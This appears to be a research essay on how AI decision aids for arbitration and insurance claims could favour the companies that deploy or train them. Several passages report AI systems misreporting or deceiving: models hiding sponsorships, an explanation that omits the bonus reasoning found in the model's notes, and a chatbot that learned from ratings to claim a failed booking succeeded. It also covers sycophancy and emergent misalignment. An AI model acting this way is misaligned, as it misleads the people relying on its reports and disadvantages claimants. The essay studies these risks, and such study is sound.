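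The replication also shows that the exact percentages depend on which language model is used to classify the recommendations. For the same replies, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71% with different classifying models. Estimates of how often the models concealed the sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%, so the concealment figures from Wu and colleagues deserve particular caution. An early version of the replication gave a sponsored rate of 4.7% because the classifying model reached its length limit before it could answer.

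Maier and colleagues varied the site's commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price and found that GPT-3.5's recommendations moved by at most 7 percentage points. By contrast, in Egan, Matvos and Seru's model of human arbitrators, slant grows with the fee. GPT-3.5 responded to being asked to favour a party, but hardly at all to how much that party stood to gain. However, GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and Wu and colleagues found mixed responses to the commission in newer ones.

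### Saying only whom the model reports to

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model favours the person it reports to even when its instructions demand objectivity. This matters because a deployer who wanted to look neutral would not tell the model to favour anyone. The study is the closest available test of bias toward deployers, although it concerns business advice rather than disputes.

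Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. They could see that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to beat the target by $40,000 in half the trials and to miss it by $30,000 in the other half, where a cut would secure the bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version of the prompt also told it to be objective and to consider the company's long-term value.

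Because some reaction to a missed target may be reasonable whoever the model works for, So and Imas measured how much larger the recommended cuts became when the bonus was at stake, and compared this increase between reporting lines. The cuts grew by 8.1% of the budget when the models reported to the chief executive and by 4.3% when they reported to the auditor. The reporting line accounts for the 3.8-point difference, about $2,900 on a $75,000 research budget.

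The design resembles the definition of tilt, with the auditor version representing a tool that doesn't serve the deployer. The comparison is imperfect because the models cut more to secure the bonus even when they reported to the auditor, and 41% of their explanations to the auditor in those trials mentioned the bonus. If cutting more for the bonus was itself a bias toward management, the 3.8 points understate the total bias.

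The main result is statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), but two checks support it. The effect was absent for an equipment purchase that didn't affect operating income. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive, the cuts grew by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive (p = 0.008). In a later experiment, the difference between reporting lines was larger, at 7.8 points, but So and Imas had left out one model after seeing its anomalous result. Including that model reduced the difference to 4.2 points.

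Only five of the eight models made significantly larger cuts for the chief executive when the bonus was at stake; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini didn't. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the models to include both responsive and unresponsive ones. The average is therefore a poor guide to models in general, and all eight are now old.

Some of the written explanations left out reasoning from the model's working notes. In one trial, the model calculated in its notes that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, then added that the bonus should not be the main consideration. Its explanation recommended ending the programme because a chemist had left and profit margins were under pressure, and didn't mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that a short explanation may omit things for innocent reasons. Even so, an arbitrator who read only that explanation would have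 no reason to suspect that the reporting line had influenced the recommendation.

Specific instructions helped more than general ones. Telling the models to consider all stakeholders hardly changed anything, but telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation cut the effect of having the bonus at stake from 9.7 points to 1.9. The deployer usually writes a decision aid's instructions, so the deployer would usually have to know what the conflict was and be willing to write it down.

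The model both reported to the chief executive and addressed its recommendation to the chief executive. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of whom the model works for from the effect of who reads its recommendation, which limits what it shows about deployers. The result carries over fairly naturally to an insurer's claims department, where the boss and the reader are on the same side. The effect could be smaller when the reader is a neutral arbitrator.

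### Legal summaries written for different roles

The experiment on German psychologists raised the possibility that a decision aid might favour one side in choosing what to include in its summaries. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) looked for this in summaries of 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarised every decision four times, prompted once as a judge, once as a lawyer for each side, and once with no role.

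Other language models then listed the facts in each decision, marked which ones helped the defence (or the plaintiff, in private-law cases), and checked which ones appeared in each summary. Summaries written for advocates included fewer facts than those written for judges, and their selection of facts was only slightly partisan. In criminal cases, summaries for defence lawyers included facts that helped the defence at a rate 1 to 4 percentage points higher than facts that hurt it, depending on which model did the marking. Summaries for prosecutors were nearly balanced. Summaries written for no particular reader favoured the defence by almost 5 points, more than those written for defence lawyers.

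Cho and colleagues conclude that the models select material to suit their role, but their automated measure of favourable facts provides poor evidence for this. The difference was much clearer in their human check, in which three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The tone and arrangement of a summary may therefore matter more than which facts it contains, though five cases are very few and the readers often disagreed.

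Much of this difference also matches instructions in the prompts. The defence prompts included instructions to set out arguments for the client and rebut objections, while the prosecution prompts included a reminder of the duty to consider evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write a partisan summary when instructed to, with a slant that counting facts may not detect. It doesn't show that a model would do so merely because one party had deployed it.

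### Adopting the client's version of events

A decision aid may also lean toward one side because it has received only that side's account. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on legal consultation using 461 Chinese and US court cases. Legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each case, one as the client believed them and one as the court found them. A simulated client was given only the first version. Each model played the lawyer, questioned the client for up to ten turns and wrote a memo on the case. A panel of other models scored the memo against both versions.

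GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. It gathered 84% of the facts but correctly handled only 58% of them in its memo. Correct handling could mean noting that the court had rejected the client's account or that the evidence was weak. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered 73% and correctly handled 53%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.562 out of 1 on the measure that combines the handling of facts with the legal issues.

Zhang and colleagues treat a high score for gathering facts but a low score for handling them as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has accepted the client's story without testing it. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported everything in its memo. But it scored zero for resolving the legal issues. It followed the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the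 bonus.

The gap between the two scores could equally reflect a lack of skill. A model that generally fails to look for a contractual basis would make the same mistake for either party. DLawBench doesn't include the comparison needed to separate the two explanations, which is to run the same case with the employer as the model's client and see whether the model adopts the employer's theory just as readily.

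The result still matters for software that an insurer runs on its own file, where the insurer's notes take the place of the client's story and the model may not be able to question anyone. The AI Arbitrator is less exposed to this risk because it hears from both parties. But the better advocate can still sway a model that hears both sides, which would help repeat players with good lawyers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this problem and notes that a judge must be open to persuasion without agreeing with whichever advocate is most convincing.

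A model can also lean toward one side without being told whom it serves. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a prototype that used models from three families to pick the stronger party in insurance and domain-name disputes. In the domain-name disputes, all of the models were biased toward the party that brought the complaint. No deployer's interest was involved, so this bias isn't tilt by itself, but it could become tilt if a company that often brings such complaints chose the software because of it.

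### A neutral arbitrator and a partisan system prompt

None of these experiments tests a tool that advises a neutral arbitrator while one party controls its instructions. The flight experiment is the best guide to the effect of openly asking a model for favour, since the deployer had an interest in the answer and the reader couldn't see the prompt. Its percentages don't carry over, because recommending a sponsored flight is ordinary commerce and a model might resist much more if someone asked it to favour a litigant. A party also wouldn't have to ask for favour, since a strict rule about paperwork could serve it just as well.

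The experiment by So and Imas suggests that even a prompt with no instruction to favor anyone could bias a tool toward the party it works for, if the prompt reveals who that is. The effect was modest and varied across models. But in claims software, a shortfall of a few percent on every claim would add up to a large sum, while each claimant would lose too little to notice.

A human reader might correct for some of this. In the main experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 people made decisions with or without advice from a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a person already preferred than against it. Yet among people who started out leaning in opposite directions, those who received advice ended up closer together than those who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learned something from the advice and discounted the flattery they expected. The benefit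 shrank when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual. Arbitrators can discount a bias this way only if they know that it exists and which side it favours, and a system prompt that only one party has seen hides both facts from them.

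## What fine-tuning and customer feedback can do to a model's judgments

Unlike a system prompt, training leaves no instructions for an auditor to read. It could make a model favour the customer in three ways. The model could learn from past decisions that already favoured the customer. The developer could reward it for output that customers approve of, or that leads them to renew their contracts. Or the people who correct its mistakes could all come from the customer's side.

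No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on one party's decisions or preferences in legal, insurance or complaints work and then tested whether the model favours that party. Existing experiments mostly concern chatbots, advice and sales pitches.

### Learning from past decisions

The simplest kind of fine-tuning shows a model many past cases along with the decision someone made in each, and adjusts the weights to make those decisions more probable. For cases x₁, x₂, … with decisions y₁, y₂, …, it minimises

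loss = − Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The formula has no term for whether a decision was right, so the model learns any undervaluation along with everything else.

The closest example to one-party training comes from warranty claims. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model on a company's past claims. The model reads a customer's complaint and its cause, then proposes a corrective action to help a claims adjuster decide. In about 80% of the cases they evaluated, its proposal was nearly identical to the recorded action.

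That is a good result if the company had handled its claims well, and nothing suggests that it hadn't. But the test measured accuracy against the company's own record, so it couldn't have revealed a bias in that record.

A model can learn a leaning from decisions whose written reasons never mention it. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which sympathy influenced human judges deciding a war crimes case, although none of their written reasons referred to it. The paper argues that fine-tuning on published opinions would be unlikely to teach a model about sympathy as such. If the model came to decide more like the judges, it would probably have learned a statistical association between features of the case and the outcome. An arbitrator who leans toward a regular customer won't write that down either, but a model could still learn that claims under that customer's standard contract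 usually fail. Deleting the customer's name from the awards wouldn't remove this association.

However, one side can win more often without the decisions being biased. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,000 disputes from an online marketplace where 17 volunteer jurors vote on each case. Sellers won 62.6% of them, even though buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence. Sun and colleagues suggest that professional sellers know the trading conventions better and so have evidence that is easier to verify. If they are right, a model trained on these cases should favour sellers about as often as the jurors did, and forcing it to an even split would make it less accurate. As with the arbitration records, counting wins can't show whether training data such as the AAA's 1,500 awards are biased. To find out, someone neutral would have to decide a sample of the cases again.

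### How a small preference grows

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, each answer gets a reward score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how this process can magnify a bias in people's preferences. Their result can be applied to a tool that decides disputes. Let p be the chance that the model sides with the customer before training. Suppose that every decision for the customer earns a reward higher by Δ than every decision against it, and let β measure how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. After training, the chance p′ satisfies

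p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(βΔ) × p / (1 − p)

If the customer had a 50% chance of winning a case, that chance rises to 73% with βΔ = 1 and 88% with βΔ = 2. A 2% chance rises to 5% and 13%. Close cases shift by many more percentage points than clear ones, just as human experts showed allegiance mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

In this theory, training amplifies a bias but doesn't create one. If customers rewarded accuracy, Δ would be negative whenever the customer was in the wrong, and training would help the other side. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments on sycophancy that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

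It is less clear how strongly people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between a chatbot's answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from crowdworkers, 8.6 in one from users voting on a public website, and 1.5 in one from annotators in five countries. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. This weakens the common explanation that models flatter people because people reward flattery.

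The results for disputes are less reassuring. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the website's voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. An insurer's staff would probably rate a claims tool more like the voters than the annotators, since they would be judging answers to their own requests. Unlike either group, they would also have their employer's money at stake.

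A developer can avoid human raters by having another model score the answers against written criteria, but the criteria can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make such a judge favour agreement, including empathy, social harmony and "user-centricity". They then trained a small Llama model to score well with judges that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Training with the judges that emphasised them produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and values picked at random moved the model in both directions. Still, a vendor could easily ask for "user-centric" draft decisions without seeing this as a request for bias.

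### From simulated users to ChatGPT

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot would claim that the booking had gone through, or try to talk the user out of the trip.

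In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and some gave it high ratings for encouraging those desires. The chatbot learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users gave such ratings, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot replaced its lies with subtler attempts to steer the user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users gave harmful ratings.

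The 2% result is the most relevant to decision aids. Suppose one insurer in fifty gives a claims tool high ratings for low valuations. The model could learn to produce low valuations for that insurer alone, identifying it by the system prompt or file layout. The vendor's average results would look normal, and so would the results of an audit that used a generic setup. But no experiment has shown this with a decision aid, and Williams and colleagues designed their scenarios so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings.

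A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

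OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when trial results look good.

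This is the best real-world evidence that customer ratings can shift a model's judgment, although OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. For decision aids, the most important detail is that the user trial missed the problem. A trial that asks users whether they are satisfied can't detect that the model is pleasing them too much. An insurer's trial of a new claims tool on its own staff would have the same weakness, and it would leave out the claimants. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because it was watching how people used the model, but claimants who never see a tool's output can't report that it has changed.

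### Training models to win customers

A vendor might also train its tool on the outputs customers choose over a competitor's. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effect of such competition on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

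The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
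| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

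The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3% reflects a 56.3% win rate among simulated customers, not a change in sales. In the first row of the table, Qwen's misrepresentations rose by 40% while its pitches became hardly any more popular, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from learning that false claims sell. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to separate these two causes.

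I still expect the pressure to be stronger for claims software, because a misled shopper may leave a bad review but an insurer has no reason to complain about low valuations.

### When only one side corrects the model

Vendors can improve a tool by training it on corrections from the people who use it. If only the company that deploys the tool sees its drafts, or only that company has staff to challenge them, most of the corrections will favor the company. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

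Suppose even-handed decisions would give consumers a win in 40% of a company's cases, but past awards gave them only 32%. A model trained on those awards reproduces the 32%, so it starts with a tilt of 8 percentage points. The company then contests only its losses, and the vendor trains the next version on the corrected decisions. If each round turns a tenth of consumer wins into losses, the win rate after k rounds is

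w(k) = 32% × 0.9^k

which gives 28.8%, 25.9% and 23.3% after three rounds. The tilt has more than doubled, to 16.7 points, and the extra 8.7 points are drift.

The drift can begin even if every correction is right. Suppose consumers should win 40 of every 100 cases, but the original model wrongly decides 12 of those for the company and wrongly decides 4 others for the consumer. If the company gets the 4 errors against it corrected and nobody contests the other 12, the consumers' win rate falls from 32% to 28%, further from the correct 40%.

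Having neutral reviewers check wins and losses alike would stop this. If they correct a tenth of the errors in each direction, the first round takes 0.4 wins per 100 cases away from consumers and gives them 1.2, and the win rate moves slowly back toward 40%. The reviewers must judge each case on its merits, however. If they reversed a tenth of each side's losses regardless of merit, the win rate would pass 40% in the third round and continue toward 50%.

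| Training round | Only the company contests | Neutral review of both sides' errors | A tenth of each side's losses reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 32.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 32.8% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 33.5% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 34.2% | 40.8% |

A fixed reference set would also work. The vendor could keep 1,000 varied cases out of training, have neutral experts decide them, and run each new version on them before release. If these cases resembled the rest, the experts would find for the consumer in 400, the original model in 320 and the first retrained version in 288. The vendor would have to compare each version with the experts or the original model, not only with the previous version. If it blocked only updates that lowered consumers' win rate by more than four points from the previous version, all three rounds would pass, because they lower it by 3.2, 2.9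 and 2.6 points.

Real correction data can also be one-sided, and not always in the company's favour. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that a large online marketplace uses for appeals by sellers it has blocked. Two of the three authors work at Amazon. The tool draws on records of senior reviewers rechecking appeals that junior reviewers had rejected. Any correction in these records therefore helps the seller, and appeals that junior reviewers wrongly granted never appear. But the marketplace's own review process determines what counts as correct.

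In its first four weeks, the tool agreed with the senior reviewer in 132 of 136 cases. Du and colleagues stress that it never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked, which is the error the marketplace most wants to avoid. A seller would care more about the tool blocking someone whom the reviewer reinstated. The published figures imply that this happened once, too rarely to suggest that the tool favors the marketplace. But if the marketplace chose future versions by how well they avoided wrongful reinstatements, it would be training or selecting for its own interests.

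Models may also give in too easily when someone objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from raw models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. The raw models already deferred to answers suggested in the prompt, but they largely kept their own answers when a user merely objected. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often. If the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned answers they held firmly about as often as those they held loosely. If a decision aid behaves like this, a company whose staff can challenge the aid's drafts will win some challenges regardless of merit. Training the next version on the results would build these gains into it.

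### Effects beyond the training examples

Fine-tuning on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this "emergent misalignment" and found that it did not occur when the code was secure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it also did not occur when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code itself.

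Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including law and personal finance. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Later work has confirmed the effect but found it uneven. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside the field of training, while Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies considerably from question to question.

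I doubt that training a model on slightly stingy settlements would make it recommend crimes such as bank robbery. All or most of the training examples in the experiments above were bad, but most decisions in a real claims file are presumably reasonable. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the share of incorrect examples, and that further training on a couple of hundred harmless examples could reverse it in a model trained on insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when ordinary conversations made up half of the training data, five of six models showed almost no effect.

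A more plausible risk is that what a model learns from one type of claim affects how it judges another. A model trained on an insurer's whiplash settlements might learn to give less weight to reports of pain, and then undervalue burns too. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason for auditors to include types of cases that the training data didn't cover. Training that seems to concern only a model's tone can also affect the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for a warmer tone also became more sycophantic.

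### What could limit the risk

Fine-tuning can make a tool fairer as well as worse. In the warranty study, the fine-tuned model did much better than general-purpose models given only prompts. Misreading technical notes can hurt either side, so a claimant may benefit from a tool fine-tuned for the field. Developers can also train against a known bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. An equivalent penalty for wrongly favoring the deployer would require examples in which a neutral person had marked the deployer as wrong.

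Some of the benefit may be available without changing the model's weights. Du and colleagues tested an unmodified model on what appears to have been a few dozen seller appeals at most, and it agreed with senior reviewers 70.8% of the time. Giving it past cases as plain text lowered agreement to 63.0%, but organising those cases into a structured record of evidence and checks raised it to 95.8%. An auditor could read such a record, but would also have to check the tool's settings, because the marketplace can make its criteria stricter without retraining it.

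Vendors have reasons to refuse to tune a tool for one customer. Each custom version costs money to maintain, and a vendor that sells to both insurers and claimants' lawyers would risk losing one group by favouring the other. There seems to be no public record of how often vendors refuse. If all of a vendor's customers are insurers, refusing custom versions wouldn't help much, because the shared version could still serve their common interest. A deployer also may not need the vendor's consent to tune a tool. The warranty model ran on the company's own premises and was based on one whose weights anyone can download.

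Developers of the large commercial models also publish rules for how their models should treat users. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two of these. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer a user toward an agenda of its own, including by leaving out certain viewpoints, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. An insurer that fine-tuned a chatbot to hide claimants' best arguments from them would go against the spirit of both.

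Published rules don't guarantee the behaviour, however. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own maker than of the other companies, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this. The cause is unknown, and the study concerns developers, not deployers. But it shows that released models can favour the company that trained them, and that detecting this can take thousands of answers.

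The developer's rules also protect users, but claimants are often not users. A model that helps an insurer's claims handler argue for a low payout may be fully complying with those rules.

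## Tools already in use: claims software, medical review and AI arbitration

Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange in Latin America, refers some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, an online service where a randomly selected panel of crowdsourced jurors decides disputes. The complaints concern unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a 2026 Wolters Kluwer blog post by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, describes what happened when language models decided 99 of these complaints. This is the most direct evidence so far on AI adjudicators, because the disputes were real and each model had to choose between a company and its customer.

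The models worked under the same decision rules as the human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. The researchers then gave the same cases to the next version of Claude in a replay test.

| Model | Consumer wins | Lemon wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

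The two versions of Claude agreed in 88 of the 99 cases. The newer version sided with Lemon in ten of the 14 cases that consumers had won under the older version, and with the consumer in one case that Lemon had won. Lemon's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

### Why the newer model sided with the company more often

Ast and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the cases where the decision changed and concluded that Opus 4.8 applied a stricter burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also rated Lemon's defence as weak but still required the customer to prove the claim. Ast and colleagues add that the same logic explains the one decision that moved toward the consumer.

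This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the change neutral. Lemon holds the login and payment records, so requiring claimants to document everything is harder on customers. The newer version also interpreted ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, whereas many legal systems interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones that drove its decision, as So and Imas found with their business advisers.

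Nobody had tuned either version for Lemon. Decisions in the replay moved in the company's favor, but this is not drift as defined here, because nothing suggests that the company's interest caused the shift. The shift would become tilt if a company noticed it and chose the newer version for that reason. A company that accepted every upgrade could get the same benefit without noticing.

The post reports no repeat runs. A language model may decide the same file differently the second time, so chance may account for some of the 11 changes. However, rerunning an unchanged model should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. No neutral expert decided the cases either, so Opus 4.7 may have been too generous or Opus 4.8 too strict.

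All three authors also hold positions at Kleros. Ast is its founder and chief executive, George directs its research and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Their finding that single models disagree suits a company whose product is a panel of jurors, and they recommend panels of several AI models. They do link to their data, so others can check the results.

A panel can average out the quirks of individual models but not a leaning they share. If the three models in the table had decided cases by majority vote, consumers would have won the four cases in which both versions of Claude found for them. ChatGPT's three votes for consumers could have added at most three more, for a total of four to seven wins, at most half as many as Opus 4.7 alone gave them.

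### Software that insurers can adjust

Insurers were adjusting claims software for their own use long before language models existed. One such program, Colossus, estimates the value of injury claims, and the US insurer Allstate used it to guide settlement offers to people hurt in car accidents. Insurers "tune" the program from time to time. According to CLM, an association for claims professionals, this means updating the amounts it assigns to injuries of a given severity to reflect recent settlements of similar claims.

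State insurance regulators spent 18 months examining how Allstate used the claims software Colossus. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The regulators had found that Allstate didn't tune the software consistently across its regions, according to Automotive Fleet, so similar injuries could have been valued differently in different places. But a New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that regulators found no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims" and that the program had been a "black box" to them.

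Allstate defended Colossus in a statement quoted in ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement*, saying the examination had found that the software made claims handling more objective and efficient. It attributed the $10 million to regulators' need for training in claims technology. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims* reports that Allstate agreed, among other changes, not to require its claims staff to settle solely on the value Colossus recommends, and not to reward them for settling close to it. These terms protect human judgement but don't ensure that the recommended value is fair.

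The Consumer Federation of America accused the regulators of missing the main problem by ignoring evidence that Allstate had deliberately cut payments to turn its claims department into a "profit center". It also objected that the settlement kept the examination's findings confidential. In the Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*, Romano, a former Allstate claims manager, described two ways staff could lower the software's valuations. They could remove outliers from the data used to tune it, or choose injury codes that produced lower values. Romano said the regulators had never contacted him, although they had interviewed more than 40 current and former claims workers.

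Regulators found inconsistent tuning, but their conclusion contradicts the allegation of deliberate underpayment. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the confidential findings.

Tuning could also cause drift that nobody planned. If Colossus guides Allstate's offers and most claimants accept them, the settlements used in each tuning partly reflect the previous tuning. As a made-up example, suppose removing unusually high settlements lowers the average by 3% at each tuning, and new settlements follow the software's values. After five tunings, the values would be about 14% lower, though each tuning would look like a routine update to match the market. The regulators did not report this kind of compounding decline.

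### An adjustable threshold at EviCore

EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews doctors' requests for scans, cancer treatment and other expensive care on behalf of more than 100 insurers. The news organisation ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated EviCore using internal documents and dozens of interviews, mostly with anonymous sources. They describe an adjustable setting that some insiders call "the dial".

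EviCore's algorithm scores each request for its chance of approval. It approves requests that score above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can refuse. Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review. If the company wanted more refusals, it could, for example, review every request scoring below 95% instead of below 75%.

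Suppose that with the threshold at 75%, staff review 100 of every 1,000 requests and refuse 40. Raising it to 95% sends them another 300 requests, most of them sound, and they refuse 30 of those. Refusals rise from 40 to 70 although the medical guidelines haven't changed. An auditor who looked for patients the algorithm had wrongly refused would find none, because the algorithm never refuses anyone. The extra 30 refusals aren't necessarily wrong, since the algorithm may approve some unnecessary care at the lower threshold.

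A former employee said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Aetna didn't directly say whether it used them, but said it never automates refusals on medical grounds. Cigna didn't respond to questions about whether it did. Former employees also told ProPublica that EviCore sometimes changed the setting without its clients' knowledge when it wasn't saving them enough to justify its contracts. One would expect this of a vendor that fears losing customers, but the claim rests on anonymous accounts.

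The setting could also move in patients' favour. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, insurers could ask EviCore to approve more. Complaints can therefore counteract a tilt if they come from someone whose business the insurer wants to keep.

In a statement on EviCore's behalf, Cigna said the company uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care. EviCore says it doesn't interpret its guidelines differently for different clients. That could be true even if the former employees are right, because the threshold determines which requests staff check against the guidelines. Cigna also said the teams that develop algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers. But even independent reviewers can receive more cases if someone else moves the threshold.

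Under some contracts, if an insurer spends, for example, $10 million a year on MRI scans, EviCore can take over paying for them and keep some or all of the money it doesn't spend. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any rules. He was more troubled by the payments, which he thought cast doubt on whether the reviews were objective.

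EviCore turned down almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7% in private Medicare Advantage plans nationally. This is weak evidence of excessive refusals because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures, where more requests may be questionable. But refusal rates can also understate the harm. In Vermont, requests for heart scans fell by 38% in just over a year under EviCore. The company attributes such declines to doctors making fewer inappropriate requests, while doctors say the process also discourages legitimate ones.

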